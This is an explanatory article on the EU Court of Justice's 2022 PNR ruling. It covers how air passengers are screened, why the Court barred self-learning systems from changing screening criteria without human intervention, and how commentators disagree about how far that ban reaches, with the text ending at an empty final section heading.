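# The EU Court of Justice's 2022 ruling against self-learning AI in air passenger screening (Ligue des droits humains, C-817/19)

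## How are air passengers screened, and how did the system come before the Court?

On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that police units may not screen air passengers with self-learning AI, meaning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. The case, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), challenged the PNR Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/681), which requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national police units for use against terrorism and serious crime. The Court left the Directive in force but interpreted it narrowly, including by reading it to bar self-learning systems.

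### What the airlines hand over

PNR stands for passenger name record, the file that an airline keeps on each booking. An annex to the Directive, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), lists nineteen headings of PNR data. They include the passenger's name, travel dates and itinerary, as well as the means of payment, the travel agent, the seat, the baggage, the names of other people on the same reservation and every later change to any of these. Passengers supply most of this information, and nobody verifies it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviews the Directive's first two years, contrasts PNR data in this respect with advance passenger information, the basic identity details that carriers gather at check-in, usually from the machine-readable part of a travel document. An airline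 that also holds those details must send them with the PNR data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union observed in 2017 that a passenger's whole record can show their travel habits, relationships and finances, and sometimes their diet or state of health, even though a single detail such as a seat number reveals little.

Airlines have to send only the passenger data they already collect. They send it twice, first between 24 and 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. The duty covers every passenger on every flight between the EU and a non-EU country, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU.

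The data go to a Passenger Information Unit (PIU). Every member state except Denmark, which takes no part in the Directive, must have one. A PIU is a law enforcement authority or a branch of one, and the police and other services may second staff to it. The PIU screens and stores the data, passes results to the police and other competent authorities, and exchanges data with its counterparts abroad and with Europol, the EU's police agency.

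### A computer, then a person

Before a flight arrives or departs, the PIU carries out an advance assessment, which begins with an automated check. The computer can compare each passenger's data with databases such as the Schengen Information System, through which European police and border authorities share alerts, or Interpol's register of stolen and lost travel documents. This finds people and documents that the authorities are already looking for. The computer can also compare the data with pre-determined criteria, a set of features fixed beforehand, to pick out people whom no police force has yet suspected of anything.

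The Commission illustrates such criteria with a passenger who flies a route that drug traffickers commonly use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. None of this is an offence, and many innocent people do all three, but the combination prompts the PIU to examine the passenger more closely. National authorities also gave the Commission the examples of a booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would be likely to choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. The Directive requires the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific. It forbids basing them on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, and requires the PIU to review them regularly.

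When a passenger's data match a database entry or the criteria, the system produces a hit, which Thönnes (2021) describes as an automatically generated match that a person still has to review. A member of the PIU's staff then examines the case individually and either confirms or discards the hit. The PIU may pass the data on only after this review, and the police may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger based solely on the computer's result. Human review is important because the automated step uses unverified data and many of its hits are false positives.

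The criteria come partly from past and current investigations and from intelligence, according to the Commission, and partly from PNR data themselves. The Directive lets a PIU analyse its stored data to create or update criteria. For example, if an analysis shows that traffickers have moved to a new route, the PIU can write a new rule and test it on old records. The Directive makes the PIU responsible for setting the criteria but does not specify what tools the PIU may use.

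One candidate is machine learning, which builds a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. An analyst who wants to catch drug couriers might write a rule that flags tickets for a particular route bought with cash within a day of departure, and can give a reason for each condition. A learning program would take thousands of past records, some marked as belonging to couriers, and adjust the weight of each feature until its scores separated the two groups as well as possible. The resulting rule may rely on combinations of features that no investigator thought of, and it can change again if the program keeps learning.

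In 2021, before the judgment, the legal scholar Thönnes reported that academic research, policy papers and the GFF, a German civil rights organisation, generally discussed pre-determined criteria as a likely product of self-learning algorithms. This was more an expectation than a description of daily practice. In 2020 the Commission found that some member states were still at an early stage of using criteria of any kind, because this takes more analytical and technical work than checking names against a list.

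### From Brussels to Luxembourg

Belgium implemented the Directive on 25 December 2016 with a law that went well beyond its requirements. The law covered trains, buses, ships and tour operators as well as airlines, and it applied to journeys within the EU. It also allowed the use of passenger data for monitoring by the intelligence services and, in part, for border control and against illegal immigration.

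The Ligue des droits humains, a not-for-profit human rights association, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court on 24 July 2017 to annul the law in whole or in part. An association has almost no way to challenge an EU directive directly before the Court of Justice, but it can challenge the national law implementing the directive and ask the national judges to refer questions about the directive to that Court. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* examines the case as a lawsuit aimed at more than the Belgian law.

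The Ligue argued that the law violated privacy and data protection because it collected too much data, covered all passengers without distinction, defined its "pre-screening" method too vaguely and kept the data for five years. It also argued that, by covering travel inside the EU, the law indirectly brought back border controls. The Belgian government answered that the processing was an essential tool against terrorism and serious crime, and proportionate to that aim.

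In October 2019 the Constitutional Court suspended the case and referred ten questions to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the outcome, explains that in this procedure a national court asks what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. The Court of Justice answers the question, and the national court then decides the dispute in line with that answer. The answer also binds other national courts where a similar issue arises, so the ruling in a case about a Belgian statute also governs PIUs in other countries.

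The Belgian judges did not mention artificial intelligence in any of their ten questions. The closest is the sixth, on whether the EU may have all passengers screened against databases and criteria when nothing suggests that they pose a risk. But the judges raised the subject when explaining their doubts. They cited a 2016 opinion by the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The committee had warned that predictive algorithms with self-learning capacities may use constantly evolving criteria, which makes it hard for people to foresee how the system will treat them. The Belgian court added that it seemed technically impossible to define the criteria any further.

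Fifteen governments submitted observations, as did the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and two EU bodies concerned with data protection and fundamental rights. The Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges that the Court convenes for its more important cases, heard the case on 13 July 2021.

Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella gave his Opinion on 27 January 2022. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who independently proposes a solution to a case before the judges deliberate, and the judges are free to reject it. According to the Court's press summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19* (2022), Pitruzzella accepted the automated screening of all passengers but not the general storage of their data for five years. He would have struck out one of the nineteen data headings as too vague. He also concluded that PIUs could not use machine-learning systems that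 leave people unable to find out why the algorithm produced a hit. In their judgment that June, the judges agreed with him about machine learning but not about the data heading.

### Two earlier rulings on automated analysis

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already considered this kind of screening in Opinion 1/15, issued in July 2017. The European Parliament had asked in 2014 whether a planned agreement on sending PNR data to Canada was compatible with EU law, and the Court found that the draft was not. (This "Opinion" was a Grand Chamber decision on a draft treaty, not the advice of an Advocate General.) The Court reasoned that how deeply automated analysis intrudes into passengers' lives depends essentially on the models, criteria and databases that the authorities use, and that analysis of unverified data always carries some margin of error. The models and criteria therefore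 had to be non-discriminatory, and specific and reliable enough to identify people who might reasonably be under suspicion. The EU and Canada renegotiated and signed a new agreement in October 2024, according to the European Commission's web page *Passenger name record (PNR)*.

The other precedent, *La Quadrature du Net* of October 2020, concerned, among other things, a French law on the automated analysis of telephone and internet data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the law aimed to detect links that might constitute a terrorist threat. The Court accepted such analysis only under strict conditions. The decision authorising it had to be open to binding review by a court or an independent body, and the models and criteria again had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.

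By 2022, the standard for what criteria had to achieve was settled. The PNR case added the questions of how criteria may change and whether a person must be involved when they do.

### Why the Directive survived

The Court did not annul the Directive, but in paragraph 111 it found "undeniably serious interferences" with Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protect private life and personal data, because the Directive seeks to introduce surveillance that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic".

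Article 52(1) of the Charter allows limits on Charter rights if the law provides for them, they leave the essence of the right intact and they go no further than is necessary for a legitimate aim. The Court found that the Directive left the essence intact, because PNR data concern only certain aspects of a person's life, particularly air travel, and the Directive bans the processing of sensitive data. It also found that the fight against terrorism and serious crime could justify even a serious intrusion. The many false positives made the system less suitable for its purpose but not useless, provided that the human review works properly. The Court considered it necessary to screen everyone on flights into and out of the EU, because exempting some passengers or places of origin would give offenders a way to avoid the checks.

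The argument depends mostly on that last step, which is open to dispute. If the aim is to find people whom nobody suspects, the authorities must, almost by definition, look at everybody. But testing whether the search is necessary to its own aim does not answer someone who thinks the state should not be searching for unsuspected people in this way. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted the result in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), and made the same complaint in the title.

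The Court limited the Directive to what was necessary, and so kept it valid, by reading it more narrowly than its words alone would require. Under an old principle of EU law, when a text can bear more than one meaning, judges should prefer the one that is consistent with the treaties and the Charter. The vague data heading, for example, covers "general remarks" in a booking, "including" a list of details about children who travel alone. Pitruzzella thought the heading invalid. The judges saved it by reading "including" as something like "only", so that airlines may send just the listed details about children under that heading.

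Judging by the titles alone, commentators seem to doubt whether the Court was still interpreting the Directive. Irion (2022), in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, presented the judgment as a repair, while another commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. A practical drawback of reinterpreting the Directive instead of annulling it is that its wording is still that of 2016, so a PIU officer who read only the statute would not learn most of what the Court now requires. But annulment would have removed the EU's common safeguards along with the screening powers, and member states that wanted PNR systems might have continued under their own rules.

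The Court also set substantial limits unrelated to AI. PIUs may use PNR data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link, even an indirect one, to air travel. A state may cover all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat; otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and keep the choice under review. PIUs may compare the data only with databases on people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. When the police ask for a passenger's data after the flight, a court or an independent authority must approve the request first, except in urgent cases, and the PIU does not count as independent. After six months, the PIU may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. The Court refused to let the Belgian judges keep any unlawful parts of their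 country's law in force for a transitional period.

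## Why did the Court rule out self-learning systems?

The Court ruled out self-learning systems in two paragraphs, 194 and 195, of a judgment more than seventy pages long. Paragraph 194 relies on a single word in the Directive. Paragraph 195 adds that such systems could make human review pointless and could stop passengers from defending themselves in court.

### Criteria that rewrite themselves

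The Court of Justice of the European Union held that criteria are not "pre-determined", as the Directive requires, if a self-learning system can change them or their weights without human intervention or review.

Suppose a PIU starts the week with a program that gives most weight to cash payment. By Friday the program has processed several hundred thousand more bookings and has shifted most of the weight to the choice of travel agency. It then screens Friday's passengers against criteria that nobody at the PIU has chosen or even looked at.

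The rest of the Directive supports the Court's view that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems. Passenger information units (PIUs) must set the criteria and review them regularly, in cooperation with the authorities that receive the hits, and a PIU has not set a criterion that a program arrived at by itself. One could object that a self-learning program's criteria are still literally "pre-determined", since they exist before the program applies them to passengers. The Court did not discuss this objection.

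The Court obliges PIUs to keep their criteria up to date, but it wants people to be involved in the updating, which has a drawback. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), compares training an algorithm to taking a snapshot. New data keep coming in, and an algorithm that cannot adapt to them soon becomes outdated. Letting the program update itself solves that problem, but its operators can then easily lose control over how it works.

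The argument from the word "pre-determined" applies even to a program whose every change could be explained, because the criteria would still have changed without anyone deciding to change them. The EU legislature could get around this argument more easily than the Court's others, by deleting the word. The new text would still have to meet the objections in paragraph 195, which draw partly on the Charter, and ordinary legislation cannot override the Charter.

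The judges relied on point 228 of Advocate General Pitruzzella's Opinion, citing it once for the meaning of "pre-determined" and once for the opacity of AI. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, Pitruzzella argued there that human review is effective only if people can understand why the algorithm produced a hit, and that self-learning systems cannot guarantee this. The judges instead defined the forbidden systems by their ability to change themselves, and gave opacity as a further reason for ruling them out.

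### Why so much depends on the reviewer

In paragraph 195, the Court first raises the concern that self-learning technology would make the individual review of hits redundant, along with the monitoring of whether the screening is lawful. That review is important because most automated hits are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, according to paragraph 106, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening turned out on review to be false positives.

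The Court took this figure from the European Commission's 2020 working document. It covers hits from both databases and criteria, so it does not measure how well the criteria work, or how well machine learning would. A confirmed hit means only that the PIU thought the police should look further, so the remaining sixth were not necessarily offenders.

*Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that the German system's database searches often confuse people with similarly spelled names, and that the booking data often lack the date of birth that would tell them apart. The system produced 78,179 unreviewed database hits in 2020, and the Federal Police and the customs investigation office seconded staff to help sort out the false ones.

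A more basic difficulty with criteria is that offenders are rare. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000,000 passengers are drug couriers, and a rule catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. That is about 5,000 innocent passengers, so only 1.6% of the rule's hits are correct. Even if analysts cut the false alarm rate to 0.05%, the rule would flag about 500 innocent passengers along with the 80 couriers, and roughly six in seven hits would still be wrong.

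People overlook this effect when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. EDRi considers the high error rate in PNR screening predictable because its targets are so rare. Gerards lists the problem among the drawbacks of machine learning, but it also affects rules that officers write by hand. The errors are therefore not evidence against self-learning systems in particular, which might even make fewer of them. But without a working review, most of the people whom PIUs reported to the police would be reported by mistake.

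If a reviewer knows that a rule flagged someone for paying cash a day before departure on a route that traffickers use, the reviewer can look for an innocent explanation. If the reviewer has only a high score from a program that has adjusted its own weights, there is nothing in particular to check, and the reviewer must either trust the score or investigate the passenger from scratch. "Redundant" is a slightly odd word for this, because the review would still be necessary. The Court seems to worry that it would become a formality. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) observes that having a human in the loop does not cure the opacity of a machine-learning system.

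The Court may have overstated this a little. A reviewer can sometimes clear a passenger without knowing what the program reacted to, for example when the rest of the booking makes it obvious that the trip is innocent. But the Court also expects reviewers to catch discriminatory hits, which they can hardly do without knowing which features produced them.

The Court had already dealt with an unexplained hit in 2006, in a case that did not involve machine learning. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the thirteen judges who decided the PNR case, begins with that earlier case, *Commission v Spain*. Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System without giving reasons. The Court held that Spain should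 first have verified whether the two posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and that Germany should make further information available for that purpose. Spain could therefore ask Germany to explain the alerts, whereas a PIU that uses an opaque program may have nobody who can explain a hit.

### A hit that nobody can explain

The Court also reasoned that, because AI is characteristically opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit. In the Court's view, passengers who cannot find out why the system picked them may lose their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, especially if they want to challenge the result as discriminatory. When Biltgen summarised the two paragraphs in 2024, he went straight from the word "pre-determined" to this argument and left out the one about redundant review, which may indicate that he finds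 this argument the most important.

Discrimination makes the problem worse because a program that looks for correlations can sort people by ethnicity or religion without having data on either. Gerards points out that seemingly harmless facts, such as the distance from someone's home to the airport or a preference for travelling by bus, can be clues to ethnicity, religion or political affiliation. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. It is difficult to remove without making the algorithm useless, and difficult to detect because it is usually unclear which combination of factors the algorithm treats as a pattern. A passenger who suspected proxy discrimination would have to prove it to a judge, even though the PIU itself might be unable to detect it.

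The Court said cautiously that understanding a hit "might be impossible" and that the technology "may deprive" people of a remedy. It named no particular system and did not distinguish between opaque models and those simple enough for a person to follow, which is one reason commentators disagree about how far the ban extends. Kuşkonmaz thinks the Court cared less about technical methods of making models transparent than about whether public authorities can answer for their decisions. On that view, an abstract mathematical account of a PIU's model would not satisfy the judges if the passenger still could not contest the hit.

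### What a lawful rule must satisfy

Paragraphs 196 to 201 set conditions for the criteria that PIUs may still use. As in Opinion 1/15, the criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The Court accepted the German government's point at the hearing that PIUs can look at how people behave when they prepare and make a journey, if the authorities' findings and experience connect that behaviour with crime. A PIU may therefore consider how someone paid for a ticket, but in general it may not rely on characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

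The criteria must also take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. The Court gave no example, but a rule that flags heavy luggage on a short trip might exempt families with small children. When PIUs conduct their regular reviews of the criteria, they must use their experience of false positives to reduce the number of new ones.

Under the Directive, screening criteria may "in no circumstances" be discriminatory, and the Court in effect read this ban as covering indirect discrimination too. A neutrally worded criterion is therefore unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Haitsma, in *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), gives the example of a profile that includes flights to or from a certain country without good reason and so picks out a disproportionate number of people of one background.

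This seems to go further than national authorities had assumed. They told the European Commission in 2020 that their computer systems made it technically impossible to collect or process sensitive data, and the Commission inferred that nobody could design criteria based on race, religion or the other forbidden characteristics. But such a filter does not remove a passenger's surname, home address or travel dates, and dates that coincide with a religious holiday can suggest a religion. Haitsma notes that PIUs cannot exclude these details without making the data useless, and that they may need statistical analysis to find which ones act as proxies.

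Haitsma's main complaint is that the Court gave no guidance on how to prevent indirect discrimination and left each PIU to work it out. The complaint is fair, because the European Commission found that four member states had not correctly transposed even the Directive's simpler rule, an express ban on discriminatory or sensitive criteria. It also found that five had not transposed the duty of the police and other authorities to avoid discrimination in their decisions.

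### Records, reasons and access

Even a rule that meets all these conditions will flag many innocent people, so in paragraphs 202 to 212 the Court sets requirements for what happens after a hit. Member states must lay down clear and precise rules for human review. PIU staff need objective criteria for deciding whether the passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the screening was discriminatory. If they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory, the PIU must not pass it on. The PIU must also keep records of both the automated and human parts of the assessment so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the human review and the automated result differ, the police must give preference to the human review.

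The police and other authorities must ensure that the passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. They need not disclose the criteria at that stage, presumably because traffickers could use them to avoid detection. If the passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

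Kuşkonmaz traces these duties to earlier judgments on people refused a visa or entry on grounds of public order or security. Kuşkonmaz takes the visa judgment to suggest that authorities must describe the system in general and also explain how it reached its result about the particular person. But the exception for state security could weaken this right in practice, because authorities usually cite security when they withhold information.

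If the PIU discards a passenger's hit, the passenger will probably never hear about it and may have no decision to challenge. Protection then has to come from the PIU's data protection officer, who must have access to the criteria and databases, and from the national supervisory authority, which is allowed to inspect them. The Court insisted that member states give both of them the staff and resources for this work.

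These provisions also explain why paragraph 195 mentions monitoring lawfulness as well as reviewing hits. The data protection officer, the supervisory authority and the judges all need criteria they can examine. Access to the program will not help them much if it has rewritten its criteria in a form that the PIU cannot explain.

### Officers can stereotype too

The Court in effect replaces the self-learning program with the experienced officer, and Gerards doubts that this is much of an improvement. People are also prone to stereotyping, and the patterns officers think they have noticed can stigmatise whole groups, so one risk of discrimination replaces another. Gerards also finds it far from obvious that human profiling would produce fewer errors or be more transparent.

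The poor quality of PNR data makes this a practical problem. According to Haitsma, the data contain many mistakes and gaps, as well as invented names and passport numbers that get into bookings after last-minute changes, and PIUs have few successful cases to analyse. Without good data for setting criteria, PIUs may have to rely on their officers' experience, which may be biased. Machine learning would not avoid the problem, because a program trained on past cases would learn largely from the records of people whom officers had decided to stop.

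The safeguards partly answer Gerards. A PIU can write down an officer's rule, and a judge or supervisor can read it and ask what evidence supports it. They might notice that it covers flights from one country but not from another with just as much trafficking. Gerards in fact considers the procedural safeguards better protection against discrimination than human intervention.

They are much less effective against a rule that looks neutral. To discover that such a rule discriminates, somebody has to compare the people it flags with the rest of the passengers, and the Court did not expressly require this. The ban on sensitive data may even make the comparison harder, because a PIU that has to delete anything revealing passengers' ethnicity or religion cannot easily count how often its rules flag a particular group.

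Human review may not help much either, because the same unit sets the criteria and reviews the hits, so a prejudice that influenced the criteria can also influence the review. Haitsma adds that the Court overlooked automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's result. Updating the criteria from experience can also entrench a prejudice, because a PIU that stops passengers on only one route will find couriers only on that route.

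Gerards suggests that the Court might have done better to set a further condition for machine learning. Developers would have to build safeguards against discrimination into the programming and training, and there would have to be mechanisms to detect and counteract discriminatory output. Such checks on output would be just as useful for the rules that officers write.

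## Which kinds of machine learning does the ruling forbid?

The ruling clearly forbids a program that changes its own screening criteria while in use. It is much less clear about programs that learn their criteria from data but stop learning before deployment, as many machine-learning systems do. Commentators have disagreed about the ruling's paragraph 194 since the week of the judgment.

### One sentence, two readings

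The Court of Justice of the European Union barred "self-learning systems ('machine learning'), capable of modifying without human intervention or review" how a PIU assesses passengers, including the criteria and their weights. The words after the comma may limit the ban or only describe what the Court was banning. On the narrow reading, a PIU may use machine learning as long as the program cannot change the criteria by itself. On the wide reading, the Court thought that all machine learning can do this and banned all of it.

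The comma and the phrase in brackets, which equates self-learning systems with machine learning in general, both favour the wide reading. In paragraph 195 the Court also writes about the opacity of AI technology as such. But the Court derived the ban from the word "pre-determined", and a program whose criteria stay fixed does not obviously conflict with that word. If the judges had wanted to exclude every kind of machine learning, they would not have needed to mention human involvement. The narrow reading therefore seems slightly better.

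The word "modifying" is also ambiguous. Every machine-learning program adjusts its weights during training, usually without anybody approving each adjustment. If that counts as modifying the criteria, the ban covers even a program that stopped learning before it screened its first passenger. The Court more likely meant changes to criteria already in use, since the PIU has no assessment process to modify until it adopts one.

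The Court's French text (2022) is the authentic one, because French was the language of the case. It has the same comma as the English, but "and" instead of "or" (*sans intervention et contrôle humains*). Read strictly, "without intervention or review" describes a program that has neither, so a PIU could avoid the ban by providing either one. "Without intervention and review" can also describe a program that lacks just one of them, in which case the PIU would need to provide both. The Court's German press release, *Nach Ansicht des Gerichtshofs erfordert die Achtung der Grundrechte eine Beschränkung* (2022), also has "and", although press releases do not bind the Court. It would be unwise to rely heavily on one conjunction, but a cautious PIU would provide both intervention and review.

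The French text suggests that "review" in paragraph 194 means control over changes to the criteria. It has *contrôle* there and *réexamen* in paragraph 195, where the English text uses "review" again, this time for the individual review of hits. This reading also makes better sense of the ban. The Directive already requires a person to review every hit, so if that were enough to make a self-learning program lawful, the ban would never apply to anyone.

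Two days after the judgment, in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, Thönnes disagreed with commentators who praised the Court for prohibiting self-learning algorithms in surveillance. Thönnes thought the Court had prohibited only algorithms that can change their criteria without human involvement "and/or" are too opaque for people to challenge their results in court. This prohibition might cover most AI software available in 2022, but security agencies could avoid it by choosing the right system.

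Kuşkonmaz calls the ruling a "de facto ban" on machine learning, but limits the ban to systems that do not guarantee the right to an effective remedy. For both authors, then, the answer depends on the system. They mainly disagree about how easily an agency could find one that passes, and Kuşkonmaz thinks it would be difficult. Thönnes and Vavoula (2023), in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, call the exact scope of the ban "debatable". They find it clear, however, that the Court insists on meaningful human intervention, a principle already in the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police.

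To make the disagreement concrete, suppose that a PIU wants to find drug couriers on a route that traffickers often use and could build its screening program in any of five ways.

### The two clear cases

The analysts could write the rule themselves. They might give a passenger three points for flying the route, two for paying in cash and two for buying the ticket at the last moment, and flag anyone with at least five points. This would flag a passenger who flew the route and either paid in cash or booked late, but not one who only paid in cash and booked late. Paragraph 194 does not forbid this rule, because people chose the features, the points and the threshold, and only people can change them. A reviewer can also see at once why a passenger scored seven. The rule must still meet the Court's conditions for lawful criteria, such as the ban on indirect discrimination.

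Alternatively, the PIU could let a program start with those points and adjust them every night, based on which hits the reviewers confirmed that day, without anyone approving the changes. The Court bars this on any reading of paragraph 194, even if the program never becomes more complicated than a table of points. If the program becomes opaque, the objections in paragraph 195 apply as well. Gerards warns that a program which keeps learning from data that reflect past discrimination can reinforce it.

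The only doubt is about later checks. If an analyst audits the points at the end of each month, the PIU could argue that this is some human "review" in the English sense. But by then the program would have screened a month's passengers against criteria that nobody had set, and a later audit cannot make them pre-determined.

### Learning a rule from old records

A PIU could also use machine learning only for research, without letting the model screen passengers. For example, a model might search recent bookings and older records of known couriers, and find that couriers on the route tend to stay less than three days and change their return flight after booking. (The PIU has no older records of ordinary passengers for comparison, because the Court lets it keep those for only six months.) The analysts would then check the pattern against closed cases, drop whatever has an obvious innocent explanation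 and write down the rest as a rule with fixed points.

Article 6(2)(c) of the Directive lets PIUs analyse PNR data to create or update criteria. It does not prescribe a method, so it seems to allow them to use machine learning for this. In paragraph 180 of the judgment, the Court says that national law may not rely, for the advance assessment, on methods that Article 6(2) does not expressly mention, but Article 6(2) does mention analysing data to create criteria. It does not name machine learning or any other technique for that analysis, so an objection that machine learning is not named would rule out every other technique too.

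In its discussion of the advance assessment (paragraphs 176 to 213), the Court does not expressly address the use of machine learning to create criteria, but a few passages are indirectly relevant. In paragraph 184, the Court refused to let PIUs use PNR data for "data mining" in various other databases, because the authorities could then build detailed profiles of people simply for planning to fly. Looking for patterns in the bookings alone does not raise quite the same objection, but combining the bookings with intelligence files would.

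The Court requires PIUs to update their criteria when the circumstances that justified them change, which also implies that each criterion needs a justification. An analyst who adopts a pattern should probably be able to give some reason for it beyond the correlation.

Gerards gives the example of an algorithm that links terrorism to late booking, internet searches about planes, frequent visits to the airport toilet and messages in a certain language. PNR data would reveal only the first, but the example shows how odd a learned pattern can be. Gerards thinks such a pattern could still serve as a pre-determined criterion. Gerards finds paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" and reads it as allowing machine learning to be used in setting criteria only under very strict conditions, with people setting the criteria or at least applying or checking them.

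Kuşkonmaz seems less willing to accept learned criteria, and describes pre-determined criteria as rules that system designers code and do not develop merely by finding patterns in data. But the word "merely" still allows a pattern that analysts have examined and decided to adopt. A PIU that uses machine learning this way therefore probably complies with the law, as long as its analysts do more than copy the model's findings.

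This may be the most important of the five designs in practice. According to Haitsma, authorities often use data mining to find the characteristics that they use to predict who is a risk, and these characteristics increasingly shape decisions at the border. It is hard to know how far this is true of PIUs. The Dutch Travel Information Portal, for example, collects, stores and analyses PNR data, but Haitsma points to a lack of technical detail about its role in generating criteria.

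### Approving the program's changes

The PIU could let the program keep learning but require an analyst to approve each change. Each week the program might propose, for example, cutting the points for cash from two to one and adding two points for a particular travel agency. This satisfies both the English and French versions of paragraph 194, because the analyst checks each change and decides whether it takes effect. Paragraph 195 adds no difficulty if the program is still a table of points.

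What counts as approval is less clear when the program is more complicated. In a neural network, a type of model that can contain millions of numerical weights, a single update may change them all at once. The analyst might see only that the new version caught 82% of the couriers in a test and the old one 80%, and so would be approving a test result without knowing the new criteria. Thönnes and Vavoula complain that the Court did not make clear what form human intervention should take.

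They also cite research on "selective adherence", the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits one's own stereotypes. They are concerned with officers who review hits, but an analyst who approves updates could show the same bias. An analyst who already distrusts the customers of a certain travel agency might be quick to accept extra points against them.

Thönnes mentions some methods of supervised and reinforcement learning as ways to combine autonomous learning with human intervention, and so perhaps to stay outside the ban. Whether they do depends on what the people involved do. "Supervised" means only that the program learns from examples that somebody has labelled. The program still works out the criteria itself, so labelling gives people little control over them.

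### A model that has stopped learning

The hardest case is an opaque model that no longer changes. A PIU might train a neural network on old bookings, then use it for a year without changing its weights. The network would give every passenger a score between 0 and 1, and anyone above 0.9 would become a hit. Nobody could say which combinations of route, payment, timing and baggage lead to a high score.

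On the narrow reading, paragraph 194 does not cover this network, because it cannot modify anything and assesses passengers in December exactly as it did in January. On the wide reading, the network is unlawful because it is machine learning. One can also argue against it without relying on the comma, since the Directive requires the PIU to set the criteria, and here the PIU chose the training data, the features and the threshold but let the program set the weights.

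Kuşkonmaz similarly argues that even if designers choose the features before training, the finished system does not automatically count as having pre-determined rules, and that nobody can classify it without technical details of how it reaches its decisions. But Kuşkonmaz also assumes that these systems continually take in new data and update their rules, which is not true of a network with fixed weights.

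The opacity argument applies in full to an opaque network that has stopped learning, because a reviewer still cannot tell why a passenger scored 0.93. It is uncertain whether opacity alone makes a program unlawful. The Court begins paragraph 195 with the use of "such technology", so opacity could be just another reason against the self-learning systems in paragraph 194. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, a survey of Finnish attitudes to PNR screening, Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and colleagues (2025) instead treat either opacity or unsupervised change as enough to rule a system out.

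The Court's reliance on Advocate General Pitruzzella gives them some support. According to EDRi, Pitruzzella objected because reviewers must be able to understand a hit. But even his Opinion leaves room for doubt. Thönnes, in *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, read it as excluding "(at least some)" machine-learning systems.

The dispute may not matter much, because the Court's requirements on reviewing hits and explaining them to passengers and judges apply to any kind of program a PIU uses. A PIU with an opaque network could hardly meet them, so the network is probably unlawful even on the narrow reading. But if the training produces something short and readable, such as a table of points, and the PIU studies it before adopting it, the result is hardly different from a rule that analysts derive from old records.

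Retraining makes the boundary less clear, because the PIU has to keep its criteria up to date. If it tests and installs a new network every January, a person at least decides on each replacement. But if a scheduled job trains and installs a new network every night, the PIU in effect has a self-updating program, even though each version stays fixed for a day.

### Would better explanations help?

The case against a fixed network rests mainly on opacity, so better ways of explaining models could weaken it. Kuşkonmaz notes that existing methods range from visualisations to mathematical equations. One might show that a passenger's score of 0.93 was due mostly to the travel agency and a late change of return date. The reviewer could then look for an innocent explanation, and the passenger could argue in court that the agency mainly serves one ethnic community. The Court said only that it "might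 be impossible" to understand a hit, so a PIU with a reliable method could argue that this concern does not apply to its program.

The method would have to be very reliable, though. Many explanations of this kind come from a simplified approximation of the model, which can point to the wrong feature. Kuşkonmaz doubts that a system for detecting unknown patterns in data as varied as PNR data will generally be interpretable. And an explanation that satisfies the PIU may never reach the passenger. Wernick and colleagues report that Finnish law keeps secret how the authorities' software works in detail, so people cannot find out how it makes its predictions.

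Better explanations would not affect the argument based on the word "pre-determined". Even if the self-updating program produced a perfect explanation of its changes every night, nobody would have decided on those changes beforehand.

Wernick and colleagues say that explainable self-learning systems could comply with the Directive if they also permit human intervention and assessment. They say this in a single sentence that relies on earlier work, and "permit" seems too weak. If officers can correct a program but never do, it still changes its criteria without human intervention.

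An agency that chooses a program whose criteria people can read, and whose changes they really decide on, is arguably doing what the Court asked. Choosing "the right AI systems", which Thönnes worries agencies will do, may therefore comply with the ruling. An agency would be circumventing the ban if its analysts approved every update without understanding it, and outsiders could hardly detect this without seeing both the program and the records of who approved what.

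## What has the ruling changed for passenger screening and other police AI?

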